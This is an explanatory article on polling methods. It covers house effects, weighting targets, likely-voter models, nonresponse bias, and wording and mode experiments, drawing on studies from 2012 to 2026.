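House effects do the most damage to approval ratings, because no election result ever corrects them. In June 2025, polls of Donald Trump's net approval (the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove) ranged from +10 to −16. Morris, in *How to rig a polling average*, puts a typical house effect at 2 or 3 points on a single percentage, or 4 to 6 on net approval. Over the previous month, eight firms that he classed as Republican-aligned, including InsiderAdvantage, Quantus Insights and the Trafalgar Group, had been about 9 points more favourable to Trump on net approval than all other pollsters. Left-leaning firms such as Navigator Research were only about 2 points less favourable than non-partisan ones.

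Morris found no statistically significant difference between the two groups before about mid-April. He can't rule out that some firms changed their methods, but he thinks the 9-point gap more likely opened because their polls were slow to register Trump's decline and the firms most favourable to him were publishing more often.

The two groups of polls differ by nine points, but the polls alone can't show which group was closer to the truth. Morris treats the larger group as the reference. The same assumption failed in Australia, though the outlier there was a single firm out of five.

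House effects do practical harm when the mix of firms publishing polls changes. Suppose eight polls put Trump's net approval at −8 and two from firms that lean toward him put it at +1. The average is −6.2. If the next ten polls split five and five, their average is −3.5, even though no one has changed their mind. Morris thinks this happened in early June 2025 to Decision Desk HQ's average, which does not adjust for house effects. It briefly showed Trump with positive net approval, 9 points above his April low, after the site added three polls from right-leaning firms or sponsors. An average of strictly non-partisan polls did not move.

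In Morris's model, removing the house-effect adjustment raised Trump's net approval from −9 to −7, and removing the other adjustments as well raised it to −4. Decision Desk HQ defends its approach by arguing that adjustments involve subjective decisions, sometimes without enough data to justify them. This objection is reasonable for the level of approval, because every house-effect correction depends on an assumed centre. The case for adjusting is stronger for trends, because the assumed centre cancels out when estimates are compared over time.

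### Different populations, and polls nobody sees

Some of what looks like a house effect arises because some firms report results for all adults, others for registered voters and others for likely voters. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) describes an election model built for *The Economist* that has one term for the firm and another for the population. An analyst can separate the two effects only if some firms poll more than one population, or if several firms poll each population.

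The gap between all adults and likely voters changes from year to year. In Morris's final 2026 poll, all adults and those certain to vote in the midterms were nearly 7 points apart in how they had voted in 2024. Perfect polls of the two groups would differ by as much on any question that divides people the same way. In 2024, people who had sat out 2020 and then voted pushed the gap the other way, since they leaned Republican, according to AAPOR. A fixed correction for "adults" or "likely voters" would therefore be wrong in one year or the other.

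Differences in who is polled do not explain the gap in Trump's approval between Republican-aligned firms and other firms. The Republican-aligned firms mostly poll registered or likely voters, so Morris compared their polls with other firms' polls of the same groups, and the gap was still about 9 points.

Selective publication is harder to assess because outsiders can't see a sponsor's unpublished polls, but a rough calculation limits how much it can explain. Suppose a campaign commissions unbiased polls of 800 people and releases only those that overstate its side's position. Sampling error gives the lead a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the released half would favor the campaign by 2.8 points too much on average. To produce a 9-point lean this way, the campaign would have to release only about one poll in seventy. Selective publication could therefore explain a lean of 2 or 3 points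 but hardly one of 9. A lean that large must come mainly from how firms find and weight respondents, or from sponsors hiring firms whose methods suit them.

The evidence from elections is suggestive at best. Republican-affiliated firms were slightly more accurate than others in 2024, but a similar AAPOR analysis found no such edge in 2022, when polls did not lean towards Democrats. A steady Republican lean explains this pattern better than superior methods do, but the pattern would be the same whether the lean arose in the interviewing or in the decision to publish.

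### Five firms in the 2026 Senate races

Firms can be ranked by accuracy once votes are counted, though a ranking reflects several factors. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, took five firms' final polls in the six Senate races that the *Cook Political Report* had rated toss-ups and averaged how far each firm's polls were from the final lead.

| Firm | Races polled | Average miss on the lead, in points |
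|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena | 6 | 2.10 |
| AtlasIntel | 6 | 2.42 |
| YouGov | 5 | 3.98 |
| InsiderAdvantage | 4 | 4.88 |
| Emerson | 4 | 7.15 |

These are distances from the result, so they include the error that all firms shared that year. They also depend on which races a firm polled. Every firm that polled Texas did badly there. Without Texas, YouGov's average falls to 2.95, while InsiderAdvantage has no Texas poll in the comparison. Luck also affects the averages, because each firm polled four to six races.

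The same polls can be compared with each other, without using the election results. AtlasIntel and YouGov both polled five of the races, and AtlasIntel had the Democrat further ahead in all five, by 1.9 to 6.0 points and by 4.1 on average. Given the firms' stated margins of error, the average gap would usually be under about 3.6 points by chance alone, so the two firms probably had different house effects. The vote count was needed to show that AtlasIntel was the more accurate of the two.

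A firm's lean on one question may not carry over to another. In Morris's 2025 model, InsiderAdvantage's figure for Trump's approval was about 5 points higher than the average poll's, and YouGov's lean was among the smallest. In the three Senate races that both firms polled, InsiderAdvantage's leads averaged only 1.6 points more Republican than YouGov's.

### Agreement on the total and disagreement on the groups

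Two firms can publish the same headline figure and still describe quite different electorates. For its review of 2024, AAPOR obtained individual responses from 24 firms. Most of their polls showed a close race between Harris and Trump. But among Hispanic voters, some surveys had Harris ahead by 25 points and others had her behind. Firms' estimates of the lead among young adults, white graduates and independents varied by 15 to 20 points.

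Polls can differ by that much about one group and still agree on the overall lead. If Hispanic voters are a tenth of the electorate, a 25-point disagreement about the lead among them moves the overall lead by 2.5 points, and a 2.8-point disagreement in the other direction about everyone else cancels it. Such cancellation is likely when firms weight to the previous election's result, because the weights constrain the overall balance between the parties but let the balance within each group vary.

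AAPOR says noise alone did not drive the disagreement and points to wording, weighting, sampling and how firms define the groups. Noise could still account for a lot of it. With 300 respondents in a group, sampling gives the lead a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so the leads in ten polls with no other error would typically span nearly 18 points. Most polls overstated Harris's support among Hispanic voters compared with post-election studies, which is stronger evidence that something other than noise was involved.

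### Vaccination surveys in 2021

Outside elections, survey results can rarely be checked against a reliable benchmark. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted first doses. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared that count with three online surveys of American adults from January to May 2021.

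| Survey | Respondents | Overestimate by May 2021, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | 14 |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | 4.2 |

The CDC's figure was 53 percent and the Facebook survey's was 70, according to Harvard (2021). Without the CDC's figure for comparison, the small Axios–Ipsos survey would have looked like the outlier, at about 57 percent against 67 and 70 for the other two. Pooling all three surveys by sample size gives 69 percent. Yet Axios–Ipsos was the only one whose intervals contained the CDC's figure about as often as they should, in 10 of 11 cases. By Meng's measure, the Facebook survey's quarter of a million weekly answers in April were as accurate as a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people.

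The Facebook survey's error came partly from not weighting on education or race. People without a four-year degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, were underrepresented by nearly 20 points. But Household Pulse weighted on both and still missed by more than ten points. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and gender, much as the Facebook survey did. Its overestimate rose from 1 point to 2, at a time when the Facebook survey's was 11. Most of the difference therefore came from who joined the surveys. Ipsos recruits its panel by post from a list of addresses and lends tablets to people without internet access. The Facebook survey reached only active Facebook users, and Household Pulse reached only households whose email or phone number the Census Bureau had.

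Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Two of three other small-to-medium online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the CDC figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. Their errors ranged from 10.7 points too low to 17.8 too high, and 29 of the surveys differed significantly from the official rates. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37 points for a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents and still 14 points for one with 2,700.

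*Big data, big problems*, a defense of the Facebook survey, argues that no one number can sum up a survey's fitness for every purpose. It says that for deciding where to send resources, the survey's effective sample was thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. The survey's ranking of states by vaccination partly supports this. Its rank correlation with the CDC's ranking was only 0.31 in March, but 0.78 in May. The survey was less reliable for comparisons over time. Its estimate was only a few points too high in January, but the error then grew, so the survey greatly exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

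### When the people who answer change

The 2012 race between Obama and Mitt Romney shows what happens when a firm's lean changes during a campaign. Obama led by about 4 points in mid-September. He fell behind after a poor first debate on 3 October, and commentators said voters were changing sides. In Pew's polls, his 51–42 lead among registered voters became a 46–46 tie.

*The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) compares how respondents in those two Pew samples recalled voting in 2008. The share who recalled voting for Obama fell from 47 percent in September to 42 percent in October, while the share who recalled voting for McCain rose from 32 to 37 percent. Either the debate had altered people's memories or a different mix of people was answering. The samples can't show which, because nobody in the October poll had been interviewed in September.

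So the researchers used a panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly. Users of the Xbox games console could answer a short daily poll, and on their first visit they gave their age, sex, education, party, ideology and 2008 vote. The analysis covers 83,283 people who joined before the debate and gave 336,805 interviews. The sample looked very unrepresentative, at 93 percent male and two thirds under 30. But it was large enough to include more than 5,000 women, and the researchers corrected it by estimating support within thousands of narrow types of voter and weighting each type by its share of the 2008 electorate.

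Corrected only for demographics, the Xbox data matched the media polls, including a six-point fall in Obama's support in the four days after the debate. Adding party, ideology and past vote shrank the fall to between 2 and 3 points, and Obama never lost the lead. People had stated their party before the debate, so the debate could not have changed their answers. Democrats had become less willing to take the poll. Among the 12,425 people who answered in both the week before and the week after, only an estimated 0.5 percent moved from Obama to Romney after correction, and 0.2 percent moved the other way.

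A panel run by the research organisation RAND gives independent support. RAND paid its members and about 80 percent of them responded, so partisan drop-out on that scale was very unlikely. The panel's swing was much smaller than Pew's.

Gelman and colleagues don't account for turnout, and they acknowledge that people who stop answering polls may also be less likely to vote. If so, the uncorrected fall would have contained some real information about the election. They doubt this was the case in 2012, because Democrats were answering as readily as before by the third debate, two weeks before the vote. Keeter observed that in 2026, by contrast, people who were readier to answer polls were also more likely to vote.

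## The same interviews, weighted by different people

Two polling firms usually interview different people, so the gap between their results reflects both chance and method. When several analysts work from the same interviews, they all have the same sample, so their figures differ only because of how they handled the answers. Such exercises are the most direct test of whether different procedures produce different figures.

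### How weights turn interviews into a lead

A respondent's weight is the number of average respondents they count for. If 40 percent of a sample are Democrats but the pollster believes that 34 percent of voters are, each Democrat gets a weight of 34/40, or 0.85. To match several traits at once, pollsters commonly use raking, which adjusts the sample to the target for one trait after another and repeats the cycle until the sample fits them all. Gelman's group used a more elaborate method, multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), to correct the Xbox interviews by narrow types of voter.

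With only one trait, the arithmetic is short. Let L be A's lead among respondents in a group and T the group's target share of the electorate. Then

A's lead = sum over groups of T × L

Suppose one firm polling the imaginary race, where A is the Democrat, interviews 800 people. There is no official count of how many voters consider themselves Democrats, so the firm must take its weighting targets from somebody else's survey, and two good surveys give different figures.

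| Group | Share of sample | A's lead in the group | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | +90 | 34% | 31% |
| Republicans | 30% | −90 | 32% | 33% |
| Independents | 30% | 0 | 34% | 36% |
| A's overall lead | +9.0 | | +1.8 | −1.8 |

Weighting the same answers to the first target puts A ahead by 1.8 points, while weighting them to the second puts B ahead by 1.8. The weights are mild in both cases, with design effects below 1.04, so the firm would publish a margin of error of 3.5 points with either target.

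### Why so much depends on the adjustment

Pollsters have adjusted samples for about a century. Morris traces simple versions of these adjustments to Emil Hurja in the 1920s and early 1930s. The adjustments matter more now because response rates have fallen to a few percent. For telephone polls, Pew Research Center's *Response rates in telephone surveys have resumed their decline* (2019) lists the surge in automated marketing calls among the likely causes.

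With response rates this low, the interviews alone establish very little. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which uses election polls to illustrate the problem of missing data, cites a May 2024 poll in which 54.4 percent of respondents preferred Trump and the response rate was below 1.4 percent. His actual support could have been anywhere from 0.7 percent, if everyone who didn't respond opposed him, to 99.4 percent, if they all backed him. To narrow that range, pollsters have to assume something about the people who didn't respond. They usually assume that within each group they weight on, people who answer hold the same views as people who don't.

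That assumption may be nearly true, and a low response rate doesn't by itself make a poll wrong. Pew Research Center found little relationship between response rates and accuracy in its studies from 1997, 2003, 2012 and 2016. The error from nonresponse depends on whether the decision to answer is related to the opinion in question, and whether the weights capture that relationship.

So pollsters have started weighting on more variables. Good Authority's *Pollsters are weighting surveys differently in 2024. Does it matter?* (2024) compares national polls from the end of the 2016 campaign with those published after Harris entered the 2024 race. The proportion weighting on education rose from just over half to 83 percent, and the proportion weighting on party or past vote rose from a quarter to about three quarters. Pew began weighting to the 2024 presidential vote in June 2025, as it explains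 in *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote*. Each added variable corrects a known imbalance but also requires the pollster to choose another target.

### Choosing who counts as a voter

Pollsters make a second set of choices when they model who is likely to vote. A cutoff model ranks respondents by their estimated likelihood of voting, keeps a fixed share, such as the top 60 percent, and drops the rest. A probability model keeps everyone and weights each respondent by their estimated chance of voting.

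In the imaginary poll with the first target, A leads by 1.8 points. Suppose that 60 percent of respondents are certain to vote, and that B leads by 3 points among them while A leads by 9 among the rest. A cutoff that keeps only the certain voters gives B a lead of 3 points. A probability model that counts the certain voters at 0.9 and the others at 0.5 gives A a lead of 0.2 points.

Pew Research Center's *Can Likely Voter Models Be Improved?* (2016) measures how much a poll's result can change when only the method of predicting who will vote changes. In September and early October 2014, Pew interviewed 2,424 registered voters about that year's congressional election, and it matched them to a voter file, a database built from official records of who has voted. Among those who went on to vote, Republicans had led by 3 points at the time of the interviews, so a perfect likely-voter model would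 have shown that lead. Pew tried 16 models on the same interviews, and the results ranged from a 2-point Democratic lead to a 7-point Republican one.

Eight of the 16 show where the differences came from. They estimate turnout with either logistic regression or a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. Each uses either the answers to seven standard questions about voting or those answers plus demographic and political facts.

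| How Pew estimated turnout | Lead with a cutoff | Lead with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, seven questions | Democrats by 2 | Democrats by 2 |
| Logistic regression, more variables | Republicans by 2 | Republicans by 2 |
| Random forest, seven questions | Republicans by 1 | Republicans by 1 |
| Random forest, more variables | Republicans by 7 | Republicans by 6 |

Pew got almost the same result whether it dropped unlikely voters or gave them less weight. The extra variables moved the lead by 4 to 6 points. Adding people's voting history from the voter file usually brought the estimate closer to the benchmark, and one random forest model then matched it exactly. However, Pew fitted these models to turnout in the same election they were meant to predict, which no pollster can do before an election.

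Later work suggests that some rules are better than others, which would narrow the range of defensible ones. Rentsch, Schaffner and Gross (2020), in *The Elusive Likely Voter*, combined people's stated intentions with demographic traits that predict both voting and falsely promising to vote. In academic surveys going back to 2008, this made the error due to likely-voter models negligible. AAPOR asked firms how they had chosen likely voters in 2024. Those that used several variables or registration records had somewhat smaller errors than those that relied on what people said about whether they would vote. Firms that gave each respondent a probability of voting also did better than firms that sorted people into voters and non-voters, which Pew's comparison gave no reason to expect. But firms that model turnout in detail tend to differ in other ways too, so AAPOR could not tell how much of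 the difference in error came from the turnout models.

### One Florida poll and five estimates

In September 2016 Nate Cohn of *The New York Times* gave four outside teams the raw data from a poll the paper had run with Siena College, and asked each to estimate the race between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in Florida. Siena had telephoned people on a list of registered voters and interviewed 867 likely voters. The stated margin of error was 3.3 points.

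| Analysts | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Margie Omero, Robert Green and Adam Rosenblatt | Clinton by 4 |
| Charles Franklin | Clinton by 3 |
| Patrick Ruffini | Clinton by 1 |
| *The New York Times* and Siena College | Clinton by 1 |
| Sam Corbett-Davies, Andrew Gelman and David Rothschild | Trump by 1 |

Cohn traced the differences to pollsters' decisions about who is likely to vote and how to match respondents to the electorate. Siena College Research Institute's *Clinton 41 Trump 40 in Four-Way Sunshine State Race* reports that, for the published estimate, the pollsters scored each person's chance of voting from their stated intention and voting record, and combined the score with a weight for party registration, age, region, gender and race.

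Gelman's team used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). Gelman attributes the gap between its result and the others mainly to party registration. Registered Democrats made up a larger share of the sample than the team expected in the November electorate. The team based that expectation on Florida's 2012 voters, with an allowance for change. Siena also weighted on party registration but got a different result.

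A range of 5 points surprised Gelman at first, but he then decided it was smaller than it looked. Five estimates spread over 5 points have a standard deviation of about 2 points for the lead, or about 1 point for either candidate's share. Chance in drawing 867 people gives the lead in this race a standard deviation of about 3 points. Adding the two variances would widen the margin of error on the lead from about 6 points to about 7. Processing would then account for a good deal of the 1.5-point deviation assumed earlier for a poll's whole procedure, though five estimates are too few to say precisely how much.

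Dean Eckles, commenting on Gelman's post, asked whether the methods would still disagree if the sample were enormous. If the surplus of registered Democrats was bad luck, an analyst who corrects for registration and one who doesn't will get different answers from this sample, but their answers would converge in a large one because the surplus would vanish. Part of the 5-point range could therefore come from how the analysts handled a chance surplus. Eckles suspected that Gelman's method would still give a different answer from the others in an enormous sample, but five estimates from one sample can't show whether he was right.

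Trump won Florida by 1.2 points, closest to the estimate from Gelman's team. But the interviews took place eight weeks before the vote, so the result is weak evidence about who weighted them best.

### Twelve versions of one national poll

The Florida analysts each made one set of choices, while Josh Clinton, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, tried many in *Poll results depend on pollster choices as much as voters' decisions* (2024). He took a national online survey of registered voters from mid-October 2024 and dropped respondents who were unsure how they would vote or had not given full demographic details, which left 1,718. He then weighted them in every way he thought a reasonable pollster might.

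| Weighting | Harris's lead | With a likely-voter weight added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | |
| Demographics of the 2016 electorate | 7.3 | |
| Demographics of the 2022 electorate | 8.8 | |
| Demographics of the 2020 electorate | 9.0 | |
| 2020 demographics and past vote, 15% new voters | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 2020 demographics and past vote, 5% new voters | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| 2020 demographics and Pew's party figures | 3.9 | 4.3 |
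| 2020 demographics and Gallup's party figures | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Most of the variation in Harris's lead came from the political targets. After demographic weighting, 40 percent of the sample were Democrats and 31 percent Republicans. Pew's benchmark for the country was 33 and 32, and weighting the sample to match it took 5.1 points off her lead. Gallup's benchmark was 28 and 31, and using it instead took off another 3.0. So about five of the eight points came from the decision to use a party target at all, and three from the choice between Pew's and Gallup's.

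Other choices mattered less. The choice of past electorate moved Harris's lead by up to 1.7 points. People who did not vote in 2020 ("new voters") made up a quarter of the sample and favoured Harris by 58 to 42. Assuming that they would make up 15 percent of the electorate instead of 5 percent added 1.5 points to her lead. The likely-voter weight never moved the lead by more than 0.4 points, because Harris's and Trump's supporters rated their chances of voting about equally. That small effect is particular to this sample and year, since turnout rules produced a 9-point range in Pew's 2014 survey.

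Trump won the national vote by 1.5 points, so all twelve versions overstated Harris's margin, by 2.4 to 10.5 points. Opinion may have shifted a little in the last three weeks, but the true margin when the poll was taken was probably outside the range of defensible answers.

### Party targets in a 2026 midterm poll

A similar exercise on a different poll produced a much smaller range. Morris (2026), in *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party*, reweighted the monthly polls that Verasight conducts for his publication. Verasight sets the published weights using census demographics, the 2024 presidential vote and a three-year average of party identification from a large annual Pew survey. Morris reconstructed these weights and applied other party targets to the interviews from May to July 2026.

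The published polls had Democrats ahead by an average of 7.1 points on the generic ballot. Replacing the three-year average with Pew's 2026 figures alone, which were better for Democrats, raised the lead to 7.9. Then counting independents who say they lean towards a party as members of that party raised it to 8.7, and giving the leaners on each side their own weighting target raised it to 9.2.

The last step matters because Verasight and Pew had different shares of independents who lean towards a party. In Verasight's data, 13 percent of adults were independents who leaned Democratic, 10 percent leaned Republican and 16 percent leaned neither way. Pew's figures were 19, 15 and 10 percent. Verasight's published weights had already matched the total share of independents to its target of about 40 percent, but that target does not determine how many of them lean towards a party.

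The range is narrow partly because the sample is also weighted to match the 2024 vote. When a new party target reduces the weight on Republicans, the weighting program gives more weight to independents who voted for Trump, so that the sample still shows him winning in 2024 by about 1 point. When Morris removed the 2024 vote from the weights, switching to Pew's 2026 figures raised the lead to 10.0 points instead of 7.9, and the sample's recalled vote shifted to a 2-point Harris win.

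### A Wisconsin primary poll

Primaries offer no such anchor, because most of the candidates' supporters belong to the same party. In *I re-analyzed the raw data from Wisconsin's primary polls*, Morris examined the August 2026 poll by State Navigate, a non-profit that polls state races. Francesca Hong led David Crowley by 23.8 points in the raw interviews but lost the primary by half a point. State Navigate's weights barely changed the raw lead, because the sample already matched the pollster's targets.

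Morris thought the targets described the wrong electorate. He drew two lists of past primary voters from the voter file, and in both, about 52 percent were over 65 and 2 or 3 percent were under 30. State Navigate had adjusted the file's figures in light of other recent primaries and assumed that 9 percent would be under 30.

| Weights applied to the August interviews | Hong's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 23.8 |
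| Past primary voters, by party, age, race, sex and education | 13.8 |
| The same, plus ideology and income | 2.4 |
| Election result | −0.5 |

The voter-file targets cut the error on the lead from about 24 points to about 14. In his later article on polls as models, Morris says the error fell to about 10 points, but in his original analysis 10 points is the size of the reduction. Adding ideology and income removed another 11 points. For ideology he had to use an exit poll from the 2016 primary, in which 25 percent of voters called themselves very liberal, compared with 38 percent of the re-weighted sample.

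Morris chose these weights after he knew the result, and a pollster in early August could reasonably have rejected them. The file gives a birth year of 1800 for many Wisconsin voters whose ages are missing. About half of those State Navigate reached said they were under 30, so the file undercounts young voters. When Morris assumed a higher share, 70 percent, the lead with the demographic targets rose from 13.8 to 19.7 points.

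The weights that came closest to the result may not be the best ones. Morris guesses that the race moved about 6 points towards Crowley after the final polls. If so, Hong was ahead by 5 or 6 points when the interviews ended, and the weights that gave her a 2.4-point lead overcorrected.

He also has an interest in the outcome, because he had built a weighting program for State Navigate in exchange for access to its data. His finding that the targets were at fault, not the processing, clears that program. In his favour, he reproduced the published figures from the raw files, and State Navigate did not see the analysis before he published it.

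### How much of the range pollsters use

The scatter between polls depends on how often pollsters give each answer, and these exercises show only which answers a competent analyst could defend. Clinton's twelve figures have a standard deviation of 2.6 points on the lead, or 1.3 on a candidate's share, even though they span 8 points. This is close to the figure from Florida, where independent teams made their own choices.

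Even that probably overstates the spread in practice, because the versions at the top of Clinton's table use no political target, and by 2024 only about a quarter of national polls did without one. Good Authority analyzed that year's polls, holding interview method, date and population constant, and estimated that Harris's lead was almost 2 points smaller in polls that weighted on education and just over 1 point smaller in polls that weighted on urban, suburban or rural residence. Weighting on party or past vote was associated with a difference of only 0.1 or 0.2 points.

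This can be reconciled with Clinton's finding that a party target could take 5 to 8 points off the lead, because the two studies compare different things. Clinton changed the weights on one sample that had too many Democrats. Good Authority compared different firms, and a firm whose sample is already balanced has less reason to weight on party and would gain less from doing so. Pollsters choose weights in response to their samples, so varying the weights on a fixed sample tends to exaggerate how much firms' results differ. Firms have also been converging on similar targets, and AAPOR's re-weighting experiment supports this as an explanation for the close agreement among polls in 2024.

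### Errors that every set of weights shares

Giving a group more weight can make a poll worse if the members who answered aren't typical of the group, as in the earlier example of less educated respondents with an unusual interest in politics. The independents in Clinton's sample, who split 51 to 49 for Harris, would be another case if independents who backed Trump were less willing to take polls.

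Morris's tests on past elections show how much this can matter. He applied the same kinds of party target to the Cooperative Election Study, the large academic survey that Meng and Chooi also used. For 2024, demographic weights alone gave Trump 43.2 percent of the two-party vote, when he actually won 50.7. The simplest party target raised his share to 48.4 percent, and the more detailed ones raised it to about 50. For 2020, demographic weights alone gave him 41.9 percent, the simplest party target 45.2, and the more detailed ones about 45.4, still more than 2 points below the 47.7 he won.

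*Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (Metrick and Wang, 2026) estimates the size of the imbalance in the same survey. Among people whom official records confirmed as voters in 2020, the odds of a Republican appearing in the sample were about 0.6 times those of a Democrat. In an evenly divided electorate, this would produce a sample 37.5 percent Republican. The survey's own weights removed about 62 percent of the imbalance, measured on the log-odds scale. Metrick and Wang needed information from outside the sample to remove much of the rest. They estimated the bias from the 2020 results and carried the correction forward to 2024, but the 2024 estimates were still off by 1.7 points on average.

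### Why the margin leaves these choices out

A margin of error describes how much a poll's figure would vary if the firm drew another sample and weighted it to the same targets, so it leaves out the effect of choosing different weights. Some firms include the design effect and call the result a modelled margin of error, as *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* notes, but this adds only the extra variance that unequal weights cause. For Clinton's poll, the simple formula gives 2.4 points whether the weighting puts Harris ahead by 0.9 points or by 9.0.

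In his own polls, Morris also accounted for the margin of error in Pew's party figures, which come from a survey themselves. He varied the figures at random 500 times and added the resulting uncertainty to that of the poll. The margin came to about 2.9 points on the published lead and 3.4 with separate targets for leaners, because a more detailed target brings more of Pew's sampling error into the poll. Neither margin includes the gap between 7.1 and 9.2, because both assume that the analyst has already decided how to count leaners.

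Interviewing more people does not reduce this disagreement. In the formula for A's lead, a larger sample gives a more precise value of L for each group but does not change T, which the pollster takes from outside the poll. If the imaginary firm had interviewed 80,000 people, the margin of error on the lead would be 0.7 points. A would lead by 1.8 points with one target and B would lead by 1.8 points with the other, so the two intervals would not overlap.

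Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* describes a test of different weightings on more than 30,000 interviews from online panels. Pew compared the weighted results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys. No other statistical method reduced the average error by more than 0.3 points compared with raking, but adding political variables to the demographic ones reduced it by 1.4. When the sample grew from 2,000 to 8,000 people, the average modelled margin of error shrank from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias stayed at 6.3.

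## Experiments that change only the question or the way it is asked

Researchers measure the effect of a question with a split ballot, in which they divide one sample at random, give each half a different version of the question and compare the answers. One firm recruits both halves in the same week and weights them to the same targets, so a shortage of young respondents, for example, distorts both halves equally. Any gap between the halves therefore comes from the change in the question or from chance.

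The gap between the two halves of a split ballot has twice the margin of error of the whole poll, or 6.9 points for 800 respondents, because each half has fewer people and the gap contains sampling error from both. One split ballot of that size can easily miss a wording effect of 4 or 5 points. A split ballot also can't show whether one version measures an opinion badly or the two versions measure different opinions.

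### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

Since 1973 the General Social Survey, an academic survey of American adults, has asked whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on a list of problems. In 1984 its researchers began trying other wordings on random parts of the sample. Smith (1987) reported in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* that 25 percent of people asked about "welfare" that year thought the country spent too little on it, compared with 64 percent of those asked about "assistance to the poor". In 1985 the figures were 19 and 65 percent.

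Smith (2006) compiled 15 rounds of the experiment, with about 29,300 respondents, in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*. The welfare gap averaged 43.7 points and stayed between 38 and 47 in every round. Ten other items also had two wordings. The table lists eight of the 11 pairs, with the average gap in the share answering "too little", regardless of which wording got the higher share.

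| Standard wording | Alternative wording | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | 43.7 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | 26.3 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | 10.2 |
| Improving the condition of blacks | Assistance to blacks | 7.0 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | 6.4 |
| Improving the nation's education system | Education | 4.0 |
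| Improving and protecting the environment | The environment | 1.3 |
| Space exploration program | Space exploration | 0.1 |

The remaining topics, health, foreign aid and defence, had gaps of about 1 point or less, so the median gap was 4 points. Most of the changes mattered little, but two had very large effects, and it would have been hard to predict which two. The word "assistance" drew more support than the alternative wording when the question was about the poor, but less when it was about cities.

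A wording effect can also change over time. The gap between "halting the rising crime rate" and "law enforcement" averaged about 12 points up to 1994 and 8 points afterwards. Crime fell in the 1990s, and Smith suggests that more people noticed that the standard question wrongly described it as rising, though he could not test this.

Smith tested whether the two welfare questions measure the same opinion. He reasoned that if "welfare" were only a harsher label for the same thing, people's other views should relate to both answers in the same way. For the most part they did, though more weakly for "welfare". The exception was that in 1984, people who thought their taxes were too high tended to oppose more spending on welfare but were slightly more likely than others to want more spent on the poor. Smith concluded that "welfare" also brings to mind waste and fraud. The evidence is a little shaky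 because the link between taxes and welfare spending vanished in 1985, a year he treats as an outlier.

Smith rejected the idea that "welfare" is a code word for race, because racial attitudes were related about equally to both answers. Albertson and Jessee (2022), in *Moderator Placement in Survey Experiments*, repeated the experiment with 1,590 people recruited online and found the wording effect much stronger among those who scored high on a scale of racial resentment. The two findings are hard to reconcile, though they are nearly forty years apart and come from very different kinds of sample. The effect was also smaller in the online sample, where the drop in "too little" and the rise in "too much" together came to 27 points. In the General Social Survey, the drop in "too little" alone was 44 points.

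Albertson and Jessee also cite Huber and Paris, who argue that people take the two terms to describe different policies. Someone could consistently want more food aid for poor families and less cash for people who don't work. If most respondents hear the questions that way, neither poll is wrong, and the 44-point gap is between opinions on two different policies funded from the same budget.

Questions about deportation more clearly measure two opinions, because they describe different people. Scanlon reports in *Poll shows mixed views of Trump's policies, including deportations* that 68 percent of adults in the Marquette Law School Poll of April 2025 favoured deporting immigrants who were in the country illegally, but only 41 percent did when the question described people with jobs, years of residence and no criminal record. By February 2026, Marquette Wire reports, the figures were 56 and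 44 percent. The first had fallen by 12 points while the second had barely changed, so the two questions can't be measuring one opinion with a constant error. Stanford's *Deportation Policies*, a review of such polls, finds near-universal support for some versions that mention violent crime.

Respondents may sometimes hear different meanings in two wordings that the pollster considers equivalent. For *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011) asked 2,267 people whether the phenomenon was real, using one term or the other. Among Republicans, 44 percent said "global warming" was real, while 60 percent said "climate change" was. Some people might see a cold winter as evidence against global warming but not against climate change.

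### The same question in a different setting

Answers can also depend on the order of the questions. In a statewide Kentucky survey reported in *Effects of Question Order on Survey Responses*, McFarland (1981) asked general questions about people's interest in politics and religion either before or after specific questions on the same subjects. People expressed significantly more interest when the general questions came last. Their interest in politics presumably didn't grow during the interview, so the difference looks like error in measuring a single quantity, though no order is neutral, including asking the general questions first.

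In an experiment in *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) changed only whom the question mentioned. They showed people small falls in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better, got worse or stayed about the same. Some versions mentioned President Obama and others a Republican Congress. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the same figures 5 to 10 points lower when the question named the party they opposed.

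Having an interviewer ask the questions can also affect the answers. In the summer of 2014, Pew Research Center randomly assigned members of its online panel to answer 60 questions either by telephone, with an interviewer, or on the web. Pew's *From Telephone to the Web* reports results for 3,003 people. The two groups differed by 5.5 points on average, with gaps ranging from 0 to 18 points. The average is somewhat inflated because Pew counted whichever answer category showed the larger gap on each question, and because chance alone would produce gaps of a point or two with about 1,500 people in each group.

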